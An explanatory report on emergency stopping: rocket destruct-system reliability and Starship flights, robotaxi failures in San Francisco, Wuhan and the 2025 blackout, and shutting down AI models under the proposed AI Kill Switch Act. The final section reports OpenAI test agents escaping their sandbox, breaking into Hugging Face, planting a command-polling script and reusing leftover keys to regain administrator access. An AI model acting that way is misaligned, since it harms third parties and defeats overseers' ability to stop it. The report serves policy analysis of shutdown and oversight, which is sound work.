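Nobody can run 2,995 full trials, because each one destroys a rocket. SpaceX hopes to launch Starship up to 120 times a year from Florida, according to the Spokesman-Review. Even if it deliberately destroyed every rocket it launched at that rate, the trials would take about 25 years.

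### What component tests can replace

Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. An earlier FAA rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a *predicted* reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, based on a statistically valid model that accurately represents the system.

If ten parts all have to work, their reliabilities multiply, so each needs about 0.9999. Showing that directly would take almost 30,000 trials per part. This is feasible for a relay or a receiver, which a machine can operate day and night. An explosive charge works only once, so manufacturers fire a sample from each batch and assume the rest are alike. They can also make the test harder than the flight, for example by using less explosive than the real charge contains. If the charge still cuts the metal, that gives more confidence than a success under normal conditions.

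Redundancy reduces the number of trials much further. Suppose the system has two complete chains, each with its own battery, receiver and charge, and either can destroy the rocket. Both fail with probability (1 − r)², where r is the reliability of one chain. To keep this below 0.001, r must be at least 0.968, and demonstrating that takes only 94 trials without a failure.

That saving is possible only if the chains fail independently. If a common-cause failure, such as a design error in both receivers, disables both chains once in 1,000 times, it alone accounts for the entire allowed failure rate. Testing one chain at a time might never reveal it. The 2011 rule therefore also requires a search for single failure points, parts whose failure disables the whole system, and for sneak circuits, unintended current paths that can cause trouble even when every part is working.

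If either chain can destroy the rocket, a second chain also roughly doubles the risk of a spurious stop, in which a false signal destroys a healthy rocket. Coded commands and the safety device between detonator and charge keep that risk low. For most of the flight, a spurious stop would destroy the rocket but probably kill no one, so it makes sense to accept more of this risk on a rocket than on an aircraft with passengers.

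The calculation can only include failures that somebody has thought of. A model could count the command, the detonators and the charges as working even if the charges were too weak to break up the rocket. Starship's first flight exposed a weakness in this last step.

### Starship's delayed break-up

SpaceX first launched the full Starship on 20 April 2023, from Boca Chica, Texas. The launch pad's foundation failed, and the rocket later left its planned path. The FAA (2023) wrote to the company that the autonomous flight safety system issued a destruct command, but that Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay".

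Accounts of the delay range from about 40 seconds to nearly a minute. The longer figure comes from SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as quoted by Fortune (2023). Either is much longer than the few seconds that the system's limits are supposed to allow for. If the rocket in the earlier example had kept accelerating sideways for 40 seconds, its impact point would have moved about 60 km. But Starship was tumbling over the Gulf of Mexico, so its thrust did not push it steadily in one direction.

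The first three of the five links in a remote stop appear to have worked: the computer recognised that the rocket had broken its limits, decided to destroy it and issued the command. The delay was in actuation. Either the charges fired late, or they fired on time and the tanks stayed together until the tumbling tore them apart. SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA* (2023) explains that the investigation report is not public because it contains proprietary information, so outsiders cannot check which happened.

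The report listed 63 corrective actions, including redesigns to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, and more analysis and testing of the safety system. According to Fortune, SpaceX said it had upgraded the system. The FAA would not let the company fly again until it had carried out the actions needed for public safety. This was a strong regulatory response, but it came after a licensed rocket had flown with a destruct system that worked too slowly.

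### Starship flights up to November 2026

The second flight, in November 2023, also ended in an explosion. Fortune (2024) reports that the FAA required another 17 corrective actions, including redesigned booster hardware and more fire protection for the upper stage. SpaceX said that the safety system had destroyed the upper stage after its engines shut down early. There appear to be no reports of another long delay afterward.

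After the two break-ups over the Caribbean, the ninth flight missed its goals and another Starship exploded on a test stand. The tenth and eleventh flights, in August and October 2025, went well, according to Antena 3's *Nava Starship a SpaceX a ajuns pentru prima dată pe orbită*.

The booster had problems again on the twelfth flight, on 22 May 2026. After separating from the upper stage, it could not light all the engines it needed to fly back, and it hit the Gulf hard. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. SpaceX had planned to bring the booster down in the sea, so the failed landing did not put a town at risk. The FAA closed its review on 13 July, clearing the way for the next flight (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026).

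SpaceX used the same principle on the fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026, when Starship first reached orbit. One engine on the upper stage shut down early during the climb. The stage burned its other five for longer and entered what SpaceX calls a "passively safe" suborbital trajectory, which would have brought it back down even if it could not restart an engine. Flight controllers approved the last burn into orbit only after checking the remaining engines (David, *SpaceX Report*, 2026). A rocket has no safe state in the air, but its operator can choose a path that ends in an empty stretch of ocean if an engine fails, which the Predator's lost-link route did not provide.

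On the same flight, SpaceX triggered the booster's termination system as a demonstration after the booster had finished its landing burn at the surface of the Gulf. KERA News' *SpaceX’s Starship launches from South Texas, returns to Earth with a thud* (2026) also describes the demonstration as planned.

The fifteenth flight, on 13 November, was the first on which SpaceX planned to catch both stages with the arms of its launch tower. The booster aborted its return because of a guidance problem and hovered offshore. It then cut its engines, and its termination system triggered, according to *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch*, on Space.com. Diverting a booster that may not land safely to the sea protects the tower and everything around it, but the booster is lost. The upper stage continued into orbit, and the tower caught it after about 22.5 hours, EconoTimes'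 *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage After Booster Explodes in Gulf* (2026) reports. SpaceX had said beforehand that it would bring the stage back to the tower only if controllers confirmed that the systems needed for re-entry and landing were healthy, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026).

The two terminations in the autumn of 2026 are encouraging, but they were easier than the one in April 2023. Both boosters were low over the water with their engines off, and SpaceX had deliberately burned off most of the first one's liquid oxygen. Breaking up a rocket high in thin air, with its engines running and more propellant in its tanks, may take longer. Even if both systems worked instantly and the conditions were identical, two successes in two trials would show a reliability of only about 22% at 95% confidence. The rest of the evidence has to come from component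 tests and calculations, which SpaceX has not published.

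## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic and one that pulled over

A robotaxi that cannot continue its trip can usually either stop in its lane or try to pull over. Pulling over is normally better. In Wuhan, China, in 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in traffic, some on elevated expressways, and several collisions followed. But in San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi that had already stopped in its lane almost certainly made a pedestrian's injuries worse by pulling over.

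### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. A human driver in a Nissan, who later fled, hit her at nearly 22 mph and threw her into the next lane. A driverless car in that lane, run by GM's subsidiary Cruise and carrying no passengers, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped on top of her. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

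Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission, with many of Exponent's technical passages blacked out. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

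| Time after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Cruise's remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

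The car detected the impact but misjudged where it had been hit. Its software located the impact by checking where the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had last tracked an object. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore inferred a side impact, and the car tried to reach the outermost lane and stop there instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact.

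The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have left it where it was. But its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software moved the car anyway. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

The software's failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect its choice of response, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles as a pedestrian. One camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because it detected that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

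### Why staying put would have been safer

The car had stopped on a street with a 25 mph limit. If it had stayed there, the main danger would have been someone running into the back of it. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

Let b be the probability that somebody is under or against the car after an impact, D the expected harm of driving off if so, and S the harm of staying. If pulling over is otherwise harmless, driving off is worse when:

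bD > S

If S is 0.001 serious injuries, the invented value for a quiet street in the decision rule, and D is 0.5, driving off is worse once b exceeds 0.2%. Even with the motorway value of 0.02 for S, the threshold is only 4%. After a car has struck something that its own software treats as a pedestrian, b is surely higher than either threshold.

Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff after any collision. In this case, the wait could have been very short, because Cruise's staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. One saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

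A fixed rule could enforce the wait by holding the brakes on after any detected impact until a person releases them. The rule would have relied only on the software's inference that the car had hit something, which was correct. It would sometimes leave a car in traffic after a trivial bump, and the car would stay there longer if the network was down. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier strandings may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly.

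Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. A system that detects broken parts would therefore not have flagged a problem, and a backup computer that takes over only when the main one fails would not have done so. The software was working, but it was limited in what it could infer from an unusual scene.

Such flaws are hard to find by driving. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software in 950 cars, estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles, and at those rates it had a 61% to 95% chance of covering five million without such a collision. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the corrected software.

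The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had shown officials the full video, or tried to, over poor internet connections, but had not mentioned that the car had moved. It did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them.

### The night the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls about stopped robotaxis at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

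A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Carscoops (2026) puts the number at around 200 and reports several collisions. Wang (2026) notes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that some of the videos showed robotaxis being hit from behind. The police said nobody was injured and all the passengers got out safely.

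The doors opened normally, but The Standard reports that some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours to get out. A passenger on an expressway with no pavement has to wait for someone to fetch them, so the harm continues long after the car stops.

The cars' emergency buttons gave mixed results. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger who saw an on-screen message that help would come in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out. In ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger said that the system cut off his SOS calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

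### Two accounts of the cause

The police's preliminary finding was that a "system failure" caused the stoppage. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said more specifically that Baidu's engineers had sent the cars a command to stop and collect data on the spot. If this is true, the cars stopped because of a remote command that was never meant for an emergency.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng, gives a third explanation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped as they were designed to, but it cites no source. The customer service agent's remark about a network fault also suggests a lost connection, though an agent on a busy night may have known little about the cause.

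"System failure" could mean either explanation. An official in Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had given details. FintecDaily reports that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or explained what it had changed.

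The right remedy depends on the cause, which is unknown. If engineers sent a command, Baidu needed a limit on how many cars one person could stop, such as the rate limit with a second approver described for lenders and dealerships. If the cars lost their link, they needed a better way to finish their trips alone, and a limit on commands would not have helped. Investigators could determine the cause from records stored in the cars, which should show either an incoming command or an expired timer.

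In both versions, one event outside the cars stopped many of them at once. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) makes this point about centralised cloud systems in general, and counts Wuhan as the second mass robotaxi failure in under four months. Wuhan has more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The failure stopped up to a fifth of them, depending on which count is right. The others may have been parked or charging, or the fault may have reached only part of the fleet.

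### The licence freeze

China's government responded by stopping new permits for the whole industry. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the suspension also blocked companies from expanding their fleets or starting new tests, and required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. Four national agencies called in eight of the largest companies and told them to inspect their own systems, according to Carscoops. Companies with existing permits could keep operating, and Pony.ai continued operating in four cities.

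The authorities finished their review in late June, and The Straits Times reported in July that some cities had gradually begun issuing permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen.

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. ifeng reports that residents saw its cars on the roads again from early July, some with safety drivers, and that people could book rides in three districts by 3 August. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded centre, and says some users in one of the districts waited a long time without getting a car.

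The more lasting change may be technical. According to the commentary on ifeng, drafters of a compulsory national standard for automated driving finished the version for approval on 16 June. The standard would require a car to respond sensibly using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This would address the failure described in the lost-link explanation, but it would do little against a command that the car accepts as genuine.

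### Waymo's unanswered questions

A fleet can stop without a general fault or a stop command, as Waymo's cars showed during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. The blackout affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that these requests piled up. Some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

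A modest overload can cause long waits. If 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. Most cars get a quick answer when 30 requests arrive each minute, but when 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait five minutes for a reply. The backlog grows more slowly over time only because stopped cars send no new requests.

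Waymo paused its service as the outage continued and told its cars to pull over and park. It then returned them to its depots in waves, to avoid adding to the congestion or blocking emergency vehicles. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for emergency crews.

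If the cars request fewer confirmations, they depend less on a service that fails when they need it most. But each confirmation was also a check on the driving software, which Waymo required as a precaution early in its deployment. Removing these checks is reasonable if employees nearly always agreed with the car, which Waymo could show by publishing how often they overruled it. The 7,000 crossings don't show whether the checks were unnecessary, because Waymo gives no matching count of the cars that got stuck.

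### What each manoeuvre needs

To pull over, a car must find a gap, recognise people and kerbs, and steer between them. If its perception is faulty, it may steer into something it failed to detect. Braking in the lane is much simpler, but it leaves the car in traffic.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting propulsion | A relay | Wherever it rolls to |
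| Braking in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to follow the lane | In traffic |
| Braking along a stored path | Brakes, steering and motion sensors | At the end of the path, usually in the lane |
| Pulling over | Perception, map and driving software | Out of traffic |

A car needs some knowledge of the road even to brake within its lane. Braking at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s (54 km/h), it needs about 38 m to stop. If it brakes in a straight line on a bend with a radius of 200 m, it ends up about 3.5 m, a full lane's width, to one side.

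The San Francisco and Wuhan cases call for opposite responses largely because different parts failed. In San Francisco, the car's software was wrong about what was next to the car, so any movement was dangerous. In Wuhan, if the fault was in the cloud or the network, the cars' cameras and driving software may have been working perfectly, and the cars could have left the expressway at the next exit. An unexpected impact is much stronger evidence of faulty perception than a lost connection is.

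Under the decision rule, with the invented motorway values used earlier, pulling over does less harm than a blind stop until the probability of a faulty controller reaches about 31%. Losing the network should barely raise that probability, but it may be well above 31% for a car that has just hit something it failed to anticipate. The limit is lower on a city street, where standing still is less dangerous.

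Cruise's cars used simpler stopping manoeuvres for more serious failures. After a moderate malfunction, the car pulled over and parked at the side of the road. If it partly lost its main driving function, a secondary one slowed it gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions. If it lost the main function entirely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

This order is sensible, but the car could follow it only by diagnosing its own condition. On 2 October 2023, the car was not in any degraded state before the crash. A person who can see that something is wrong should therefore be able to choose a simpler stop than the one the car would select.

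### A path stored before the fault

A car can plan an emergency stop before its perception fails. Several times a second, the driving computer calculates a path for braking to a standstill from the car's current position and sends it to a second computer. The second computer stores the latest path and has its own power supply and connection to the brakes and steering. If the driving computer stops transmitting, or an operator sends a stop command, the second computer follows the stored path. It tracks the car's progress using wheel rotation and a gyroscope, so it needs no cameras or trained model.

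Stolte and colleagues' example vehicle works in much the same way. The main advantage over blind braking is that the car can follow a bend or avoid stopping in the middle of a junction.

Small errors in direction limit how far the car can follow such a path. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), braking at 3 m/s² takes about 67 m. If the car's estimate of its heading is off by half a degree, it will be 0.6 m off the path when it stops. A car 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side, so it barely stays in its lane. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking at the same rate takes 150 m and the error grows to 1.3 m, which puts part of the car in the next lane. Braking twice as hard would halve the error but give drivers behind less time to react.

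The scene also changes while the car brakes. The stop from 20 m/s takes nearly seven seconds, and a pedestrian can walk 9 m in that time, enough to cross two lanes. The second computer therefore needs at least a simple radar that makes the car brake harder when something is ahead. A fixed distance threshold can do this without a trained model, although the car will sometimes brake harder for a harmless metal sign.

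The second computer can use fixed tests to catch some faulty paths from the driving function. It can reject a path that turns more sharply than the tyres can manage at that speed, or one that leaves the mapped road, and keep the last acceptable path. But if the driving computer has failed to detect a parked lorry, a smooth path into the back of it will pass both tests.

The woman in San Francisco was harmed when the car moved again after stopping, so a stored path would not have helped her. Preventing that harm would have required the rule that holds the brakes on after an impact. In Wuhan, a stored path long enough for braking would not have reached the next exit from an elevated expressway, perhaps a kilometre or more away. Only working driving software could have taken the cars that far.

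### Slowing down in the lane

If the car has to stop in its lane, it can at least brake gradually, with its hazard lights on from the start. Gentler braking led to fewer rear-end collisions in the simulation by Brettin and colleagues. On an expressway, a car that brakes at 1 m/s² from 80 km/h takes 22 seconds and about 250 m to stop, which gives drivers behind it plenty of warning. Like OnStar's slowdown, gradual braking is a poor choice if somebody may be close ahead in the car's path.

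Gentle braking mainly protects the drivers who are behind the car when it begins to slow. Drivers who arrive later have to avoid a stationary car. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 50,000 fails to avoid the stopped car. If it stays there for two hours, 2,000 drivers have to avoid it, and the chance of a collision is about 4%. If a crew removes it after ten minutes, the chance is about 0.3%.

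On a fast road, a company may reduce the danger more by reaching its cars quickly than by improving how they brake. The cars in Wuhan had their hazard lights on, and some were still hit. Hazard lights help most when the driver behind has a clear view and an empty lane to move into, and a fleet-wide stop may leave the driver with neither.

### What happens when a whole fleet stops

Stopping 150 cars on the same evening is far more harmful than stopping one car on each of 150 evenings, partly because the cars have to share recovery crews. Suppose that all 150 stop in expressway lanes, and that the company has 15 crews, each of which needs 20 minutes per car. On separate evenings, each car would block its lane for 20 minutes, for a total of 50 hours. On the same evening, the first 15 cars would block their lanes for 20 minutes and the last 15 for 200. The average would be 110 minutes, and the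 total would be 275 hours.

In general, if N cars stop at once and c crews take m minutes for each, the total time for which the cars block lanes is about:

N × m × (N/c + 1) / 2

When N is much larger than c, doubling the number of stopped cars nearly quadruples the total. At the collision rate from the previous example, the separate stops would cause about one collision altogether, and the simultaneous stop would cause between five and six.

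Two stopped cars can also block a road that neither would block alone. On a two-lane carriageway, traffic can pass one stationary car but not two side by side. Suppose the 150 cars stopped at random along 100 km of such a carriageway, divided into 2,000 sections of 50 m. There are 11,175 possible pairs of cars, so on average between five and six pairs would share a section. In about half of these pairs, the cars would be in different lanes, so nearly three sections would be blocked. Robotaxis gather where passengers are, so they would probably block more.

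A blocked section of road delays recovery crews as well as ambulances, and their detours may be blocked too. During the San Francisco blackout, some robotaxis blocked others. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that a company might have to free particular cars before it can move the rest. This may be difficult if its software and remote staff handle each car separately.

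The example leaves out at least one effect that works in the other direction. Once a jam forms, approaching traffic slows, and the collisions that still happen are less severe. That may be one reason nobody was injured in Wuhan.

### Stopping a fleet in stages

A company can avoid much of this by stopping only as many cars at a time as its crews can collect. In the example, it would stop 15 cars every 20 minutes. Each car would then block its lane for 20 minutes, and the total blocked time would fall from 275 hours to 50.

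The other cars would meanwhile keep driving, for 225 hours in total, with a suspect controller. Each car has to wait for its crew either way, so staging only changes whether it stands in a lane or drives while it waits. Staging is better if a suspect car is less likely to cause serious harm in an hour of driving than in an hour of standing on an expressway. In the example, a stationary car is hit about once every 50 hours, and a car that crashed that often while driving would be very unsafe. A minor fault or a wish to collect data would not come close to justifying a simultaneous stop on an expressway, but a software update that made cars ignore pedestrians might.

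The order of the stages matters too. A company can first send the cars on fast roads to the nearest exit, then have cars park themselves wherever they safely can, and send crews for the rest. Waymo took this approach when it returned its fleet in waves during the blackout, although its cars had no known fault in steering or perception. If a car's steering or perception is suspect, driving to an exit is as risky as any other pullover.

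The first stage can also be a test. If Baidu's engineers did send a command in order to collect data, they could have sent it to five cars near a depot. They would probably have seen within a minute that the cars stopped in live traffic, and the other cars would have been unaffected.

When the network fails, the company cannot tell the cars to stop at different times, so each car needs its own rule. Each could wait a random time of up to ten minutes before ending its trip, and use that time to leave any expressway. If all 150 cars lost their link and it returned after three minutes, only about 45 would have begun to stop. The drawback is that a car whose own fault cut the link would continue for up to ten minutes, and nobody could stop it remotely. To limit this risk, the second computer could hold the car to a lower speed as soon as the link is lost, and stop it at once if it hits anything.

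## Shutting down a large AI model

Unlike a robotaxi, a large AI model runs in many places at once. The model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company that runs it loads copies onto thousands of chips in several data centres, where they answer users' requests, a process called inference. If a server or a whole data centre fails, other software sends the requests elsewhere and starts replacement copies. This makes the service fail-operational, which customers want, but anyone trying to stop the model also has to disable the software that restarts it.

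"Off" can therefore mean several things.

| Action | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a customer's access | New requests from that customer | The model, for everyone else |
| Ending a session | One conversation or one agent | Other sessions, and jobs the agent has sent to other systems |
| Stopping inference | Everything the model itself does | Those jobs, while the weights stay in storage, ready to load again |
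| Cutting power to a data centre | Every program there, including other customers' | Copies in other data centres, and jobs on outside systems |

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as running programs or placing orders. What it has started can continue after it is shut down. A payment it scheduled or a program it started on a rented server will go ahead unless somebody cancels it. To shut down a model by cutting the power, somebody also has to disconnect the data centre's backup batteries and generators, and the model can start again when the power returns.

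In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists what the agents left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had created, disabled 311 file repositories they had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The agents had also installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a file for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the model would not have removed the script, and anyone else who could write to that file might have used it.

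A model can also use what another model has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping only the earlier agents' model would not have prevented this.

OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy. By 23 July, its staff had locked the weights and reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On 29 July, they found another saved version in the company's research systems that was still handling a little traffic, and shut it down. Regulators should therefore check a company's claim that a model is off.

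### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, valued at market prices for cloud computing, so owning cheap chips would not exempt a company. The bill would exempt systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

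The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. A regulator could take it to include training and stored copies, and the July incident suggests that the rules should explicitly include both.

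*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, also describes the ability to throttle a model as a requirement. Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary need only consider requiring throttling and other graduated measures, such as disabling one capability, suspending the system, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

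Disabling one capability can achieve much of what a full stop would. If a company takes away an agent's tools, the agent can still answer a doctor's question but can no longer run programs on other people's computers. The main risk is that the company removes the wrong capability or overlooks one.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That definition is broad enough to include some fairly ordinary malfunctions, which makes the requirement that an order be proportionate especially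 important. Without an incident, evidence of a credible risk could trigger the graduated measures, if the Secretary's rules required them, but not an emergency order.

A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the failure and lets the company reverse a mistaken shutdown. It also leaves a copy that somebody could steal or restart, so the company has to restrict access to it. OpenAI moved its copies to restricted storage, removed those in the original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

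The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, as California's restrictions on robotaxis do. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. If the company used its full 48 hours, a mistaken order could last a week before the request was decided. But suspending the order during an appeal would let a company keep a dangerous model running simply by filing one.

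Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would be crippling. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would be about 15% of revenue. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might matter more to a company of that size.

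The weakest part of the bill may be its treatment of a switch that doesn't work. A "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it does not count as a violation. A company could ignore its shutdown equipment for years, discover during an emergency that it doesn't work, and argue that it has a month to repair it. The bill also sets no deadline for the shutdown itself and doesn't require practice shutdowns, although the Secretary could add both by rule. It has no reliability requirement comparable to the 0.999 that American regulators require of a rocket's most critical flight safety systems.

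### Objections, and the bill's prospects

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers a system only once a company offers that system to others.

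The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and companies might test less if each instance could lead to a government order. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a test affects a system outside the test environment. It could also extend coverage to unreleased models of companies that already meet the revenue requirement.

Another objection is that customers will avoid American models if the government can suddenly turn them off. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, makes this argument. The administration already used this power on 12 June 2026, when it suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the letter, the share price of a Chinese AI company under American trade restrictions then roughly doubled. A share price is weak evidence of what customers did, but the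 concern is reasonable because a hospital or bank needs a supplier it can count on.

The letter's complaint is largely about a "black-box" process. The Act would improve on that process by defining the incidents that justify an order, requiring a report to Congress on each one and giving the company access to a court. The June suspension also shows the value of graduated measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, until Anthropic restored it with a filter that blocked one technique for finding software vulnerabilities. If officials and the company had agreed on the filter first, customers might have kept most of the service.

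The Act can do little about open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. The maker can shut down its own hosted copy, but not the copies on other people's machines. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how a company makes its weights available, but changing a definition does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the law would still rely on private companies' cooperation, since it concerns technical processes inside those companies, not a physical switch in a government office. The power to inspect and demand documents would reduce this dependence, but CISA would need specialists who can tell whether a model has really stopped. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer urges Congress to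 ensure that the agency has enough staff, technology and funding for the work it already does.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. He has some Republican support beyond his co-sponsor. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky also wants developers to maintain a kill switch. If the bill doesn't pass by then, it lapses and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

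The European Commission already has a related power. Since 2 August, it has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used this power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it. A market withdrawal suits a product with a lasting defect, but an agent that is breaking into another company's servers has to stop within minutes.

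### Eleven days before the alert

OpenAI's technical report gives the times of the agents' actions and the company's responses, in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in a shared software service |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find the intrusion and take the service offline |
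| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another security alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |

The alert on 19 July came about eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet. Staff then took five hours and 34 minutes to begin the stop, which was 2% of the total delay. Automating the decision after the alert would therefore have saved far less time than noticing the problem sooner.

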